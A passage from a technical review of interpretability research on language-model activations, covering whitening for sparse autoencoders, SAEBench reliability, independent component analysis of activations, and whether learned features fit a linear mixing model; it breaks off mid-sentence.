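For Gemma-2-2B the range is 0.54 to 1.60, and for Pythia-160M it is 0.65 to 1.42. Whitening divides the variances by these estimates, so new Gemma-2-2B activations, once whitened, would have variances between 0.62 and 1.85 depending on the direction, instead of exactly 1. This range is the same whatever the true covariance matrix is. The whitened data would have a condition number of about 3, a small imbalance compared with the original activations, in which one direction can hold most of the variance.

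The calculation assumes independent measurements, but activations from the same text resemble one another. Training texts were up to 1,024 tokens long, so 32,768 activations could come from as few as 32 texts. If the sample contained only as much information as 8,192 independent activations, the eigenvalue range for Gemma-2-2B would widen to 0.22–2.34, and the condition number after whitening would be about 11.

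A small collection of texts may also leave out whole topics or languages. The estimated variance would then be too low in the directions that represent them, and whitening would magnify those directions too much when such texts appeared later in training.

More data would largely solve the problem. One million independent activations, only 0.2% of the number each autoencoder processed in training, would narrow the range for Gemma-2-2B to 0.91 to 1.10. Sampling error in the covariance matrix is unlikely to have produced the gains in the benchmark, but it made the whitening tested in the experiment somewhat imperfect.

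### How reliable the scores are

In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin measured how much SAEBench scores vary when the same test is rerun on the same autoencoder with a different random seed. Two of the autoencoders were for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, the layer that Sarawatula and Klindt used. The last column of the table shows roughly how far apart two single scores must be for the difference to be statistically reliable, calculated from Chanin's standard deviations for those two autoencoders.

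| Test | Change for ReLU | Change for Top-K | Reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, 1 unit | +0.054 | +0.055 | 0.02 to 0.04 |
| SCR, 20 units | +0.095 | −0.008 | 0.03 to 0.04 |
| TPP, 20 units | +0.078 | +0.011 | 0.06 to 0.08 |

The ReLU changes are averages over at least 12 pairs, which reduces the noise further, so random variation in the tests cannot explain them. Variation between training runs is a separate source of noise. Chanin trained four similar designs with three seeds each, and a different design scored best with each seed on both one-unit probing and 20-unit TPP. This variation is less of a concern for the whitening experiment because its effects were consistent across many pairs.

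A repeatable score can still measure the wrong thing, so Chanin trained 35 autoencoders on synthetic data with known features and compared their benchmark scores with how well their directions matched the true ones. The comparison used rank correlation, which is 1 when the two rankings match and −1 when one is the reverse of the other.

Sparse probing did reasonably well. With one unit, its correlation with the match between directions ranged from 0.48 to 0.70 on tasks involving features that the autoencoders could learn. The correlation for TPP was −0.03 with 10 units and 0.46 with 100. For SCR, it was 0.65 with 10 units but fell to −0.31 with 50 and −0.64 with 500. Sarawatula and Klindt removed 20 units, which is between the 10 at which SCR was informative and the 50 at which it was misleading. Even with 10 units, an artificial autoencoder that contained the true features scored lower on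 SCR than 11 of the 35 trained ones.

On Gemma-2-2B, SCR and TPP scores with 500 units fell as training continued, which would imply that untrained autoencoders are better. Chanin concludes that researchers should not use either test. The synthetic results come from one family of artificial data, and the SCR correlation changed considerably when Chanin altered that data. Despite these limits, the synthetic results are reason enough not to treat the ReLU gains on these tests as evidence of better feature directions.

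Sparse probing is also limited because it uses only the encoder. When Chanin randomly shuffled the decoder directions of an autoencoder for Gemma-2-2B, so that every unit had the wrong one, accuracy with five units fell only from 0.858 to 0.857. The most consistent benefit of whitening is therefore to the encoder. It suggests that single units became better detectors of labelled concepts, but it is little evidence about whether the decoder's directions moved closer to the true feature directions.

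SAEBench's RAVEL test would have provided better evidence about the decoder, but Sarawatula and Klindt did not include it among their five scores. RAVEL measures whether editing an autoencoder's units can change one fact, such as the country a city is in, without changing related facts, such as the language spoken there. Its main score barely changed when Chanin repeated the test with different seeds, but shuffling the decoder lowered it from 0.70 to 0.29.

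### Other models and other ways to normalise activations

Delisle and Tan independently tested whitening on GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen-2.5-7B. They trained Top-K autoencoders with 64 active units and three seeds per model, and measured only reconstruction and the language model's prediction loss. Whitening greatly reduced the error outside the dominant direction in Qwen-2.5-7B but had little effect on it in the other three models.

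However, total reconstruction error rose in all four models. It rose by 5% to 13% in GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B and Gemma-2-2B, and was 2.4 times as large in Qwen-2.5-7B. The reported figures imply that about 90% of the extra error in Gemma-2-2B, and all of it in the other three models, lay along the dominant direction.

The same cause could explain the drop in explained variance in Sarawatula and Klindt's experiment. If so, the drop overstates how much useful content the whitened autoencoders lost. The comparison is uncertain because Delisle and Tan appear to have measured training error in whitened coordinates, which give the dominant direction much less weight.

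Delisle and Tan also compared whitening with three simpler treatments. The first sets the dominant direction aside during training and adds it back to the reconstruction. For a fair comparison, this version had 63 active units plus one number for the dominant direction. The second, coordinate normalisation, subtracts the average of each activation's coordinates and divides the result by its length. The third removes unusually large activations from the training data. The table gives the language model's prediction loss with reconstructed activations, where lower is better.

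| Treatment | GPT-2 | Pythia-1.4B | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen-2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.114 | 3.196 | 3.042 | 2.505 |
| Whitening | 4.136 | 3.202 | 3.041 | 2.465 |
| Dominant direction set aside | 4.116 | 3.184 | 3.036 | 2.465 |
| Coordinate normalisation | 4.129 | 3.201 | 3.038 | 2.656 |
| Large activations removed | 5.320 | 3.504 | 3.769 | 2.866 |

Whitening clearly helped only in Qwen-2.5-7B, and setting aside the single dominant direction worked equally well there. In the other three models, setting that direction aside gave a lower loss than whitening. Removing large activations from training was harmful because the autoencoders then reconstructed them badly, and the language model still depended on them. Most of the harm disappears if the autoencoder skips these activations. On ordinary activations, removing the large ones from training slightly reduced the error outside the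 dominant direction in every model except Qwen-2.5-7B.

Setting the dominant direction aside also made the most important features more consistent between training runs. Delisle and Tan ranked features by how much the language model's loss rose when they removed each one. In the models they class as affected by the dominant direction, the share of the top 50 features that reappeared in another run was between 4% and 39.5% with ordinary Top-K training. It rose to between 73% and 99.5% when they set the direction aside.

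The treatment did not improve probing. The average accuracy of classifiers that used the 20 most informative units changed by less than one percentage point in every model. The dominant direction alone therefore probably does not explain the probing gain that Sarawatula and Klindt found, unless the one-unit test is much more sensitive to that direction.

The usual normalisation in SAEBench is milder than any of these treatments. Karvonen and colleagues multiply all activations by one constant so that their average squared length is 1. This makes hyperparameters easier to transfer between models but leaves the correlations and relative variances unchanged.

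### What to compare before adopting whitening

The most useful baseline is an autoencoder trained with the dominant direction set aside. It needs only one extra number per activation, and in Delisle and Tan's tests its prediction loss was at least as good as whitening's, to three decimal places. If whitening does not beat this baseline on the measure that matters for a project, it is hard to justify estimating and inverting a full covariance matrix.

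The learning rate should be tuned separately with and without whitening, since whitening changes the size of the training steps. ReLU autoencoders also need separate L1 coefficients, chosen so that the average number of active units is the same in both cases. Comparing the two at several averages between 20 and 200, with at least three training seeds at each, would show whether a gain is larger than the differences between runs.

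Chanin found a newer version of sparse probing to be the most reliable test of concept detection. It uses 113 datasets instead of five and tunes the classifier's regularisation by cross-validation. The unit-rescaling control is worth running on this test too, because rescaling an existing autoencoder takes far less compute than training a new one. RAVEL is a better choice than SCR or TPP for testing edits to a model's behaviour.

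None of these tests directly measures whether the learned directions are correct. Researchers could measure this by training whitened and ordinary autoencoders on SynthSAEBench, whose 16,384 true directions are known. In a real model, they can at least report reconstruction error separately for the dominant direction and for everything else, so that a change in one does not hide a change in the other.

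## Inspection and probing: independent component analysis on language-model activations

Sarawatula and Klindt whitened activations before training autoencoders on them, using 500 million tokens to learn the dictionaries. After whitening, ICA only has to find a rotation, so it needs far less data and computation than the autoencoders, but its dictionary is not overcomplete.

### From word vectors to a baseline

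Honkela, Hyvärinen and Väyrynen (2010), in *WordICA*, applied ICA to tables of the contexts in which each word appears. Later researchers applied it to word embeddings, the vectors a trained model assigns to words. Yamagiwa, Oyama and Shimodaira (2023), in *Discovering Universal Geometry in Embeddings with ICA*, found that a few interpretable components can describe an embedding. The vector for "ferrari", for example, combines a component for cars with one for Italian things. The components were consistent across languages and embedding algorithms, and between words and images.

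*Revisiting Cosine Similarity via Normalized ICA-transformed Embeddings* (2024) extended this to embeddings from BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and Pythia. ICA components were easier to interpret than principal components, and dividing each transformed embedding by its length helped further.

Different ICA runs can return different components, so *Exploring Intra and Inter-language Consistency in Embeddings with ICA* (2024) ran ICA many times and clustered the results to find the components that recur. The components also remain partly dependent after ICA, and *Understanding Higher-Order Correlations Among Semantic Components in Embeddings* (2024) studied this dependence. If embeddings were exact mixtures of d independent features, a successful fit to enough data would leave almost no dependence.

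*Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) used ICA as a baseline for sparse autoencoders on activations from small Pythia models. For each of 150 directions per method, GPT-4 wrote a description from text where the direction's values were high, and GPT-3.5 used the description to predict the direction's values on ten other pieces of text. The interpretability score was the correlation between predicted and actual values.

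The autoencoders scored far higher than the baselines in early layers, but ICA matched them in layer 4, and the autoencoders had almost no advantage in the final layer. ICA was the best of the baselines, which also included principal components, random directions and single neurons. It converged slowly, so Cunningham and colleagues fitted it to only about 4 million activations, compared with 5 to 50 million for the autoencoders. The autoencoders' advantage did not depend on an overcomplete dictionary, since autoencoders with fewer units than the activations had dimensions scored about as well as larger ones.

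Cunningham and colleagues attribute ICA's relative success to its preference for non-Gaussian directions. Their evidence is a correlation between kurtosis and interpretability across autoencoder features, which they report as 0.24 in the text but 0.15 in the table. Even a correlation of 0.24 would account for only about 6% of the variation in interpretability scores.

### Borrowing from brain imaging

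Another group of studies treats a language model's neurons like small regions of a brain scan. Neuroscientists use ICA to find functional networks, which are sets of brain regions that are active together. *Brain-Inspired Exploration of Functional Networks and Key Neurons in Large Language Models* (2025) looks for sets of neurons that are active together. *Pruning Large Language Models by Identifying and Preserving Functional Networks* (2025) uses such sets to choose which neurons to keep when shrinking a model, and *FNF* (2026) compares them to judge whether two models belong to the same family.

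The pruning and fingerprinting studies use spatial ICA, which treats each neuron as a sample and looks for patterns over neurons that are independent of one another. This differs from the mixing model x = A s, where each input is a sample and the features are independent across inputs. Spatial ICA can therefore find groups of cooperating neurons even if the groups are active on the same inputs. Pruning and fingerprinting are different problems from recovering feature directions, so success at them is little evidence that ICA recovers features.

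### Why plain FastICA fails on activations

Liu and Han (2026) argue in *ICA Lens* that researchers underestimated ICA because standard implementations work badly on language-model activations. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reports this argument and two older objections that better implementations can't remove: classical ICA assumes as many features as dimensions, and real features may not be independent.

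Liu and Han fitted ICA to GPT-2 Small, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 3.5 2B Base, using one million activations per layer from a sample of the Pile. For comparison, they report that each autoencoder in Gemma Scope, a public collection for Gemma 2, required 4 to 16 billion tokens. They also fitted ICA to each model's table of token embeddings.

A few tokens have activations far longer than the rest, which is an obstacle for ICA. Suppose one token in a thousand has an activation of length 100 and all the others have length 1. The rare tokens then contribute about 91% of the average squared length, so they largely determine the covariance matrix that whitening uses. If they all lie along one direction, the projection onto that direction after whitening is about 32 for the rare tokens and almost zero for the others. The projection's excess kurtosis is close to 1,000, so ICA will readily select that direction.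 Outliers that point in several directions can take up several components.

The second obstacle is FastICA's stopping rule, which requires every component to settle. In Liu and Han's fits, a few components kept moving slowly or oscillating after most had stabilised, and a strict rule then rejects the whole layer. They made three changes:

1. They divided each activation by its length before centring and whitening. In the example, this cuts the outliers' share of the average squared length to 0.1%.
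2. If the strict rule failed, they accepted a fit in which 95% of the components had settled. For GPT-2's 768 dimensions, this allows up to 38 unsettled components, which they kept but marked as unstable.
3. If that also failed, they halved the number of components and tried again, down to a minimum of 16.

A component counts as converged when it changes by less than 0.0001 between iterations. If the change is measured in FastICA's usual way, as 1 minus the absolute inner product of the old and new vectors, this means the vector rotates by less than about 0.8 degrees.

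The table shows how many of GPT-2's 12 layers met each rule with all 768 components.

| Activations used | Strict rule, raw | Strict rule, length-normalised | With 95% fallback, raw | With 95% fallback, length-normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2 | 9 | 2 | 9 |
| 3,000 | 3 | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| 10,000 | 2 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| 100,000 | 7 | 7 | 9 | 9 |
| 1,000,000 | 2 | 8 | 6 | 10 |

With a million activations, length normalisation raised the strict count from 2 layers to 8, and the fallback raised it to 10. Together they reduced the total number of iterations by 21.5%. But with 100,000 activations, normalisation did not change the number of accepted layers. The strict count for raw activations also fell from 7 with 100,000 activations to 2 with a million. Some of this variation may come from the random starting points.

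Convergence is also a poor measure of quality. The highest strict count in the table, 9 layers, came from 1,000 activations, barely more than the number of dimensions. In whitened data with 768 dimensions, a typical activation has length √768, or about 28, so a direction that points at one activation gives it a score of 28. That one score produces an excess kurtosis of nearly 590 in a sample of 1,000, even if the data are Gaussian, but only 0.6 in a sample of a million. Small samples therefore contain many directions that have extreme kurtosis only by chance, and FastICA can converge to them.

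Halving the number of components can lose directions that distinguish the features, because FastICA normally reduces the number by keeping only the highest-variance principal components. The acceptance counts do not measure this loss. The reduction seems to have affected much of Gemma. The model has 2,304 dimensions, but none of the 47 components that Liu and Han later sampled from its layers had an index above 890.

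They have since released fits with the full number of components. *ICA Lens for openai-community/gpt2* lists 768 components and 20 iterations for every layer, and *ICA Lens for google/gemma-2-2b* lists 2,304 components and 50 iterations. The identical iteration counts suggest that the fits stopped at a fixed limit, and neither model card reports whether the components had settled.

### What dividing by length does to the model

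Length normalisation is nonlinear, so normalised activations no longer follow x = A s even if the original ones did. Suppose two features have perpendicular directions and each has strength 1 when active. When only the first is active, the normalised activation is (1, 0). When both are active, it is (0.71, 0.71), so the apparent strength of the first feature depends on the second. Features that were independent before normalisation are therefore dependent after it, and Comon's theorem no longer guarantees that ICA finds them. Normalisation also removes the strength of a feature that is active alone, because strengths of 1 and 3 give the same normalised vector.

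The distortion is small when many features of similar strength are active. With 40 nearly perpendicular features of equal strength, adding one more changes the length by about 1%. The distortion is severe for the outlier tokens, where one enormous value shrinks everything else towards zero, so ICA learns little about their other features.

This distortion may be acceptable because GPT-2, Gemma and Qwen all rescale activations before each layer processes them, so the normalised vector may be closer to what the model uses. *Future projects*, a page on Liu and Han's website, lists as an open question how normalisation changes the geometry of activations.

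### Non-Gaussian directions and short contexts

Liu and Han compared the excess kurtosis of three sets of directions in each layer. Random directions were close to Gaussian, the decoder directions of public sparse autoencoders were clearly more non-Gaussian, and ICA directions were the most non-Gaussian. The ICA result confirms that the algorithm worked, since it is designed to find non-Gaussian directions. The autoencoder result is more informative because autoencoder training does not directly reward kurtosis.

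The comparison is somewhat biased towards ICA because it measures kurtosis on the corpus used for fitting, and because it uses ICA's readouts but the autoencoders' decoder directions. When features overlap, projecting onto a decoder direction picks up interference that a good readout would reduce. Overfitting is probably a minor problem, since about three quarters of the components that Liu and Han later examined had an excess kurtosis of 10 or more. Testing on new text, with random rotations of the whitened data as the control, would show how much of the difference comes from ICA.

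They also measured how much preceding text each component needs. For each component, they took its strongest examples, usually about 20, and reran the model on only the last token, then the last two, up to the last 11. The component's effective receptive field is the average number of tokens needed for the component to rank again among the 15 strongest with the same sign. Components in early layers mostly needed one token or a short phrase. Components with the longest receptive fields were often most common in the middle layers.

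Components with higher kurtosis needed less context, with rank correlations between −0.41 and −0.50. Liu and Han suggest this explains why high kurtosis goes with interpretability. A component that responds to a single word is rarely active and easy to describe, while one that depends on a whole paragraph is harder to understand from a few examples. But part of the correlation may come from the measure itself, because high-kurtosis components tend to have the largest peak scores and so can lose more of their score and still rank in the top 15.

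### Can people label the components?

Two people could describe the same component differently, so Liu and Han had annotators examine a component's strongest examples, propose a label, and write sentences that should and should not activate it. A component in GPT-2's first layer labeled "after" scored −22.4 on "I went outside to play after I finished my homework" and −1.0 when "when" replaced "after". The sign of an ICA component is arbitrary, so only the size of the score matters here.

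They sampled 50 settled components from each model. Of the 150, 142 received a label, and 127 of those labels had high confidence. The most common labels were for single words (54), followed by phrases (33). Others described topics, such as video games, or longer patterns, such as the repetition of an earlier section header.

A second annotator then checked the 127 high-confidence labels with new test sentences and judged 121 supported and 6 partly supported. This annotator saw each label first and wrote the test sentences to fit it, so the check shows that the labels predict some new cases, but not that two people would arrive at them independently.

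The first round was not blind either, because the annotators knew they were looking at ICA components and could see each component's kurtosis. It also had no matched control. Even a random direction has some examples that score highest on it, and a determined annotator can often find something those examples share. It is hard to judge whether 142 out of 150 is impressive without knowing how many random directions would receive labels under the same procedure.

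de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, show why a control matters, although they did not study ICA. They tested whether the individual neurons of 12 language models carry more meaning than randomly rotated axes in the same space. They matched each neuron in one model to the most similar axis in another, then measured the correlation on new sentences. The original axes scored 0.27 and the random rotations scored 0.25. The difference was consistent across models, but random axes earned more than 90% of the score.

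The audit contains some indirect evidence that non-Gaussianity matters. Ten of the 150 components were almost Gaussian as measured by excess kurtosis, with values of 1.2 or less. Only one of them received a high-confidence label, compared with 126 of the other 140. Ten is a small sample, and the annotators could see the kurtosis values, but the difference suggests that they could not label any arbitrary component. The automated test by Cunningham and colleagues, which included random directions where the audit did not, gives similar evidence.

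Components can also help people interpret individual tokens. Liu and Han analysed a paragraph that uses "bank" four times, twice for a financial institution and twice for the edge of a river. In GPT-2, each occurrence activated a mixture of components for topics, places, grammar and repetition, rather than a single component for its meaning. The last "bank" means a riverbank, but it activated financial components because the model had processed the text only as far as "first a bank with counters, accounts, and vaults, then a bank".

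### Probing and removing concepts

Liu and Han ran two SAEBench tests, sparse probing and targeted probe perturbation (TPP), on two layers of each model. They split each ICA component into a positive and a negative side that could be selected separately in the tests, because autoencoder units are usually non-negative.

In sparse probing, ICA was competitive with public autoencoders. It consistently beat principal component analysis and ITDA, a lower-compute method that also learns a dictionary from activations. In one layer of Gemma, it beat the smaller versions of a Matryoshka autoencoder. Liu and Han plotted these results as curves without giving the values, so small differences are hard to assess.

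As with whitened autoencoders, some of ICA's success may come from how the test selects units. The selection depends on scale, and ICA gives every component a variance of 1. If the principal components kept their original variances, the difference in scale could explain part of ICA's lead over them.

On TPP, ICA beat the public autoencoders when the test removed a small or medium number of units, with strong effects on the intended concept and weak effects on others. When the test removed many units, the autoencoders caught up and sometimes did better. *Independent Component Analysis for LLM activations*, the project's main page, attributes this to ICA's limited number of components. In GPT-2, 500 units are about a third of ICA's 1,536 component sides, but less than 2% of a public dictionary with about 30,000 units.

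The advantage for small removals is hard to interpret because, in Chanin's synthetic tests, TPP scores for such removals were a poor guide to whether an autoencoder had found the true directions. Liu and Han cite this criticism and advise against relying on TPP alone.

Comparisons with public autoencoders test whether a quick ICA fit can be as useful as an already trained dictionary. They can't show that searching for non-Gaussian directions works better than training for sparse reconstruction, because the two sets of directions also differ in training text, number of units and normalisation. A fairer test would train autoencoders with 768 units on the same million length-normalised activations from GPT-2. Liu and Han did not repeat the earlier interpretability test with their improved fits, so it remains unclear whether poor convergence caused ICA's weaker scores in 2023.

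### Overlap with sparse-autoencoder directions

ICA and sparse autoencoders have different objectives, so if both found the same directions, that would be some evidence that the directions are real. Liu and Han therefore matched each ICA component to the closest decoder direction in a public autoencoder for the same layer. Most components had a moderate match. Among the audited components, the median cosine similarity was between 0.42 and 0.44 in the three models, and the highest were between 0.68 and 0.75.

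Some overlap arises by chance because the dictionaries are large. The best match for a given direction has a cosine of about 0.15 among 30,000 random directions in GPT-2's 768 dimensions, and about 0.08 among 16,384 random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions. Real directions are less evenly spread than random ones, so the true chance level is probably higher. The median match is still well above these values, but a cosine of 0.43 corresponds to an angle of about 65 degrees, so at most the two methods often find related directions.

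The closest matches can still help check labels. One component in Gemma responded to stories about women, while a public website labelled the closest autoencoder feature "positive affirmations and encouragement". Liu and Han tested that feature on a sentence about a woman's interests, which scored 99.5. Changing "She" to "He" reduced the score to 77.0, and a sentence about a man's interest in cars, football and video games scored 40.75. The public label had missed at least part of what the feature responds to.

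### Readable components and true features

A component can be easy to interpret and still have the wrong direction. In the earlier example of two perpendicular features with a correlation of 0.6, an orthogonal method misses each direction by 18 degrees. Its readout for the first feature is proportional to s₁ − 0.33s₂. If each feature has strength 1 when active, inputs with only the first feature score highest, followed by inputs with both. An annotator would see the first feature in every high-scoring example and label the component correctly. The error would still cause problems such as negative scores when only the second feature is active, or changes to the second feature when someone edits the first.

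A component that merges several features can be as easy to interpret as one that captures a single feature. If a model has separate features for legal and scientific citations, a component that combines them would still receive the sensible label "citation". Merging is likely when the model has more features than dimensions.

*Future projects* calls the maximum of d components a "hard limit". Reading the two sides of a component separately can give slightly more than d features. Liu and Han label the sides separately because each side can respond to a different pattern, like the two features that share one dimension in x = s₁ − s₂. This works only for pairs of features that point in opposite directions, and it can at most double the number of features.

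The same page suggests fitting ICA to several collections of text and combining the results. A specialised collection, such as medical papers, may use few enough features for d components to represent most of them. The combined list could then contain more than d components, but each fit would still impose its own whitening and perpendicular directions. Components that recur across collections would be more credible than those that appear in only one, although requiring recurrence would also reject genuine features that occur in only one kind of text.

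## Observation of trained networks: whether their features fit the classical model

Whitening and ICA assume that each feature adds a multiple of one fixed direction to the activation, but nothing in a network's training requires this. Both methods also use only the statistics of the activations, which contain no information about how later layers use those activations.

### Nonlinear mixtures

If activations were an arbitrary smooth, invertible function of the features, x = f(s), Comon's theorem would not apply. Hyvärinen and Pajunen (1998) showed in *On existence and uniqueness of solutions in nonlinear independent component analysis* that ICA then has infinitely many solutions, which differ in more than order, sign and scale.

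Children's heights illustrate the problem. Age and height are strongly dependent, but age and height percentile among children of the same age are independent, because the percentiles are spread evenly from 0 to 100 at every age. Age and percentile together determine height, so this pair loses no information. Height and age percentile among children of the same height are also independent and lose no information, so the data give no reason to prefer either pair. The same construction can make any measured dimension an independent component. Non-Gaussianity identifies the components in the linear case, but it doesn't help here because a nonlinear function can give a variable any continuous distribution.

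Extra information about each input can make the solution unique again. *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables and Generalized Contrastive Learning* (2018) proposes an auxiliary variable, such as a class label. The features must be independent among inputs with the same label, and their distributions must differ between labels.

Labels can help identify features even when the mixture is linear. Suppose two independent Gaussian features both have variance 1 under one label, and the first feature's variance rises to 4 under another. If the outputs are the features rotated by 45 degrees, they are still independent under the first label, but their covariance under the second is −1.5, which shows that the rotation is wrong. According to *Finite-Sample Analysis of Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis* (2026), sufficiently varied labels determine the features up to their order and a separate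 transformation of each one.

This approach can require many distinct labels, which *Generalizing Nonlinear ICA Beyond Structural Sparsity* (2023) notes may be hard to obtain. *On the Identifiability of Nonlinear ICA* (2022) avoids labels by restricting the mixing function. Its main condition, structural sparsity, limits which features affect which measured variables. Activations in superposition probably violate this condition, since each feature usually affects most dimensions.

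### Why classifiers might represent features linearly

Many networks learn from class labels, so training may provide the extra information. Klindt and colleagues argue that classifiers recover the hidden variables behind their inputs up to a linear map. They rely on a theorem from *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need To Invert the Data Generating Process* (Reizinger, Bizeul and colleagues, 2024).

In the theorem's model of the data, each input comes from a unit vector z of d latent variables. Each class c has a unit vector v_c as its centre, and its members cluster around v_c with density proportional to exp(γ⟨v_c, z⟩), where γ sets how tight the clusters are and ⟨v_c, z⟩ is an inner product. An unknown function g turns each z into a different input, such as an image. The network f turns the input into a representation, and a linear classifier gives each class the score ⟨w_c, f(g(z))⟩.

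Training minimises cross-entropy, a loss that is lowest when the predicted class probabilities are the true ones. If the classes are equally common, the true log odds between classes b and c are γ⟨v_b − v_c, z⟩, so a perfectly trained classifier satisfies

⟨w_b − w_c, f(g(z))⟩ = γ⟨v_b − v_c, z⟩

The right side is linear in z. If there are enough classes and their centres are spread out, there are d independent equations of this kind. If the representation also has d dimensions, solving them gives f(g(z)) = A z for some invertible matrix A. The network has then undone g, however complicated g was, except for a linear mixture, which ICA is designed to separate.

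The theorem assumes that training reaches the global minimum of the loss. Latent variables that don't affect the class drop out of the equations, so the theorem doesn't establish how the network represents them. The theorem also covers only the layer that feeds the classifier. Language models also learn by minimizing cross-entropy, with the next token as the class, so a similar argument might apply to their last layer. But Sarawatula and Klindt used activations from earlier layers.

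Shi and colleagues object that the theorem assumes as many latent variables as dimensions, which excludes superposition. Klindt and colleagues acknowledge this limit themselves. When there are fewer dimensions than latent variables, the left side of the equation can vary in fewer independent ways than the right. If the classes depend on all the latent variables, the network can't satisfy every equation, so it can't reach the minimum the proof requires.

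The theorem's latent variables also differ from the features that ICA and sparse coding are designed to recover. Klindt and colleagues note that the latent variables lie on a sphere and are usually all non-zero. They also aren't independent, because their squares add up to 1. Even where the theorem holds, it therefore supports the linear mixing in x = A s but not the assumptions that the entries of s are sparse and independent.

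In Reizinger and colleagues' simulations with 100 classes, a linear readout of the representation explained 99.8% of the variance in the latent variables when there were 5 of them, 97.2% when there were 10 and 82.1% when there were 20. With 5 latent variables and much tighter clusters, it explained 65.5%. Language models have hundreds or thousands of dimensions, so these results provide little direct evidence about them.

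The image experiments are closer to practice. In Shapes 3D, a set of artificial scenes, the best linear estimate of an object's size had a correlation of 0.21 with the true size when computed from pixels and 0.99 when computed from a trained network's representation. For one position coordinate in real camera images, the correlation rose from 0.44 to only 0.71. Reizinger and colleagues left out periodic variables, such as full rotations, because a network may represent them on a curve.

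An accurate linear readout also doesn't prove that the representation is linear. If a network represents a variable t as (t, t²), the points lie on a parabola, but a linear readout can still recover t exactly by taking the first coordinate.

Adding feature directions also fails to distinguish some scenes. Klindt and colleagues give the example of a blue triangle with a red square. Adding the directions for "blue", "triangle", "red" and "square" gives the same vector as for a blue square with a red triangle. A network that distinguishes the two scenes must represent something more, such as separate features for combinations of colour and shape.

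### Features on a circle

Some features may need more than one direction. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) found that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B represent the days of the week and the months of the year on circles. Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B used circles like these for calendar arithmetic, such as working out which day comes two days after Monday.

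To see how ICA handles a circular feature, let an angle θ be uniformly distributed and let the activation be

x = (√2 cos θ, √2 sin θ)

Both coordinates have mean 0 and variance 1, and their covariance, the average of 2 cos θ sin θ, is 0, so the data are already white. A readout at angle φ gives √2 cos(θ − φ). Its average fourth power is 4 × 3/8 = 1.5, so its excess kurtosis is −1.5 for every φ. Every readout has the same distribution, so any other measure of non-Gaussianity is also the same for every axis. FastICA may still return two perpendicular directions, but they depend only on sampling error and the starting point.

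Two Gaussian features also look the same under every rotation, but their coordinates are independent. The circle's coordinates are dependent under every rotation because their squares always add up to 2. The hidden variable is the single angle θ, and no linear readout recovers it.

Most text doesn't mention a day, so a circular feature can also be sparse. Suppose the activation lies on the circle for 1% of inputs and at its centre for the rest. After whitening, every readout in the plane has the same excess kurtosis, 1.5/0.01 − 3 = 147. ICA could then find the plane easily, because readouts in it are much less Gaussian than those in most other directions, but it still could not determine axes within the plane.

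A sparse autoencoder can cover the circle with many separate directions. If one unit is active at a time, 8 evenly spaced directions leave about 5% of the variance in the plane unexplained, and 16 leave 1.3%. The reconstruction is good, but the single hidden variable appears as 8 or 16 features. Shi and colleagues describe a similar case, where dictionary directions split a curved representation of a character count into separate pieces.

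Researchers disagree about whether the weekday circle is one continuous feature. Engels and colleagues reported that it reflects continuous time. According to Shi and colleagues, several correlated one-dimensional features compressed into one layer could also produce a circle.

Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested whether the positions between days have any meaning. They fitted a closed curve through the average activations for the seven days in Llama-3.1-8B and moved activations along it in equal steps at layer 2. Steps near a day had little effect on the model's later activations and output, while steps in the gaps between days had a large effect.

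The researchers also varied how strongly a sentence favoured one of two days. As the sentence became less certain, activations moved along one day's spoke towards the centre of the circle, not around the circle towards the other day. In ordinary web text, the activations formed seven clusters once they had subtracted the effect of the preceding words.

If this interpretation is right, the days fit the mixing model. Each day is a feature with its own direction, and the seven directions share two dimensions. Sparse coding could in principle recover them, since usually only one day is active. The kurtosis criterion could not recover them, because seven evenly spaced points also have an excess kurtosis of −1.5 when projected at any angle. The seventh moment is the first that varies with the angle.

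The evidence for separate states is inconclusive. The output scores for weekday names explain part of the step-like pattern, and Gupta and colleagues caution that low sensitivity may not reliably identify states that the model uses. Weekdays are also discrete, so a continuous property such as colour might give a different result.

### Variance and effect on the output

Whitening gives every direction the same variance, whether or not the direction affects the network's output. Suppose two directions each have variance 0.01. Later layers ignore the first and multiply the second by 10, so the second adds a variance of 1 to the output. Whitening multiplies both by 10. The covariance matrix would be the same if the two directions swapped roles, so it can't show which one is noise.

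Shi and colleagues describe an experiment in which a component with little variance had a large effect. The researchers estimated how small changes to an activation would affect the probability of producing each token in a language model's vocabulary, which gave one direction per token. They then split the activation vector for a concept into a sparse combination of these directions and a remainder.

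The sparse part typically accounted for only 6% to 7% of the variance. When the researchers replaced the sparse part with the corresponding part for another concept, the second concept appeared among the model's top five outputs in 59% of trials. When they replaced the remainder instead, it appeared in 5%. The models are proprietary, and Shi and colleagues found no independent replication. The method relies on a linear approximation, so it may miss other effects on the output.

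A high-variance direction can also have little effect on what a model does. Shi and colleagues cite a study by Braun and colleagues in which the highest-variance direction at one point in a model had no functional effect after the first position in a text. An ordinary sparse autoencoder used 593 hidden units for that direction, while an end-to-end version, which is also trained on how its reconstructions affect the model's output, used two. Whitening would reduce the weight of such a direction, much as it does for directions dominated by outlier activations.

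Gupta and colleagues moved activations the same distance in different directions and compared the effects on the predicted hour. They used prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around", which end just before a time. Moving the activation halfway to a neighbouring day along the fitted circle changed the prediction by less than 0.02 hours. Moving it the same distance along the part of the early-late difference that lies outside the circle changed the prediction by 1.8 hours in one direction and 1.1 in the other.

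However, high-variance directions are sometimes important. In a related set of their prompts, clock time dominated the first principal component. Researchers therefore can't reliably judge a direction's importance from its variance, whether high or low, and have to measure its effect by changing activations or computing gradients.

### Learning from pairs of inputs

Pairs of related inputs can provide information that single activations don't. Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations*, train autoencoders on the differences between two activations. For example, descriptions of a pink, round, matte frame and a grey, round, metallic frame differ in colour and texture but share a shape and an object. If the mixing model holds, the difference is

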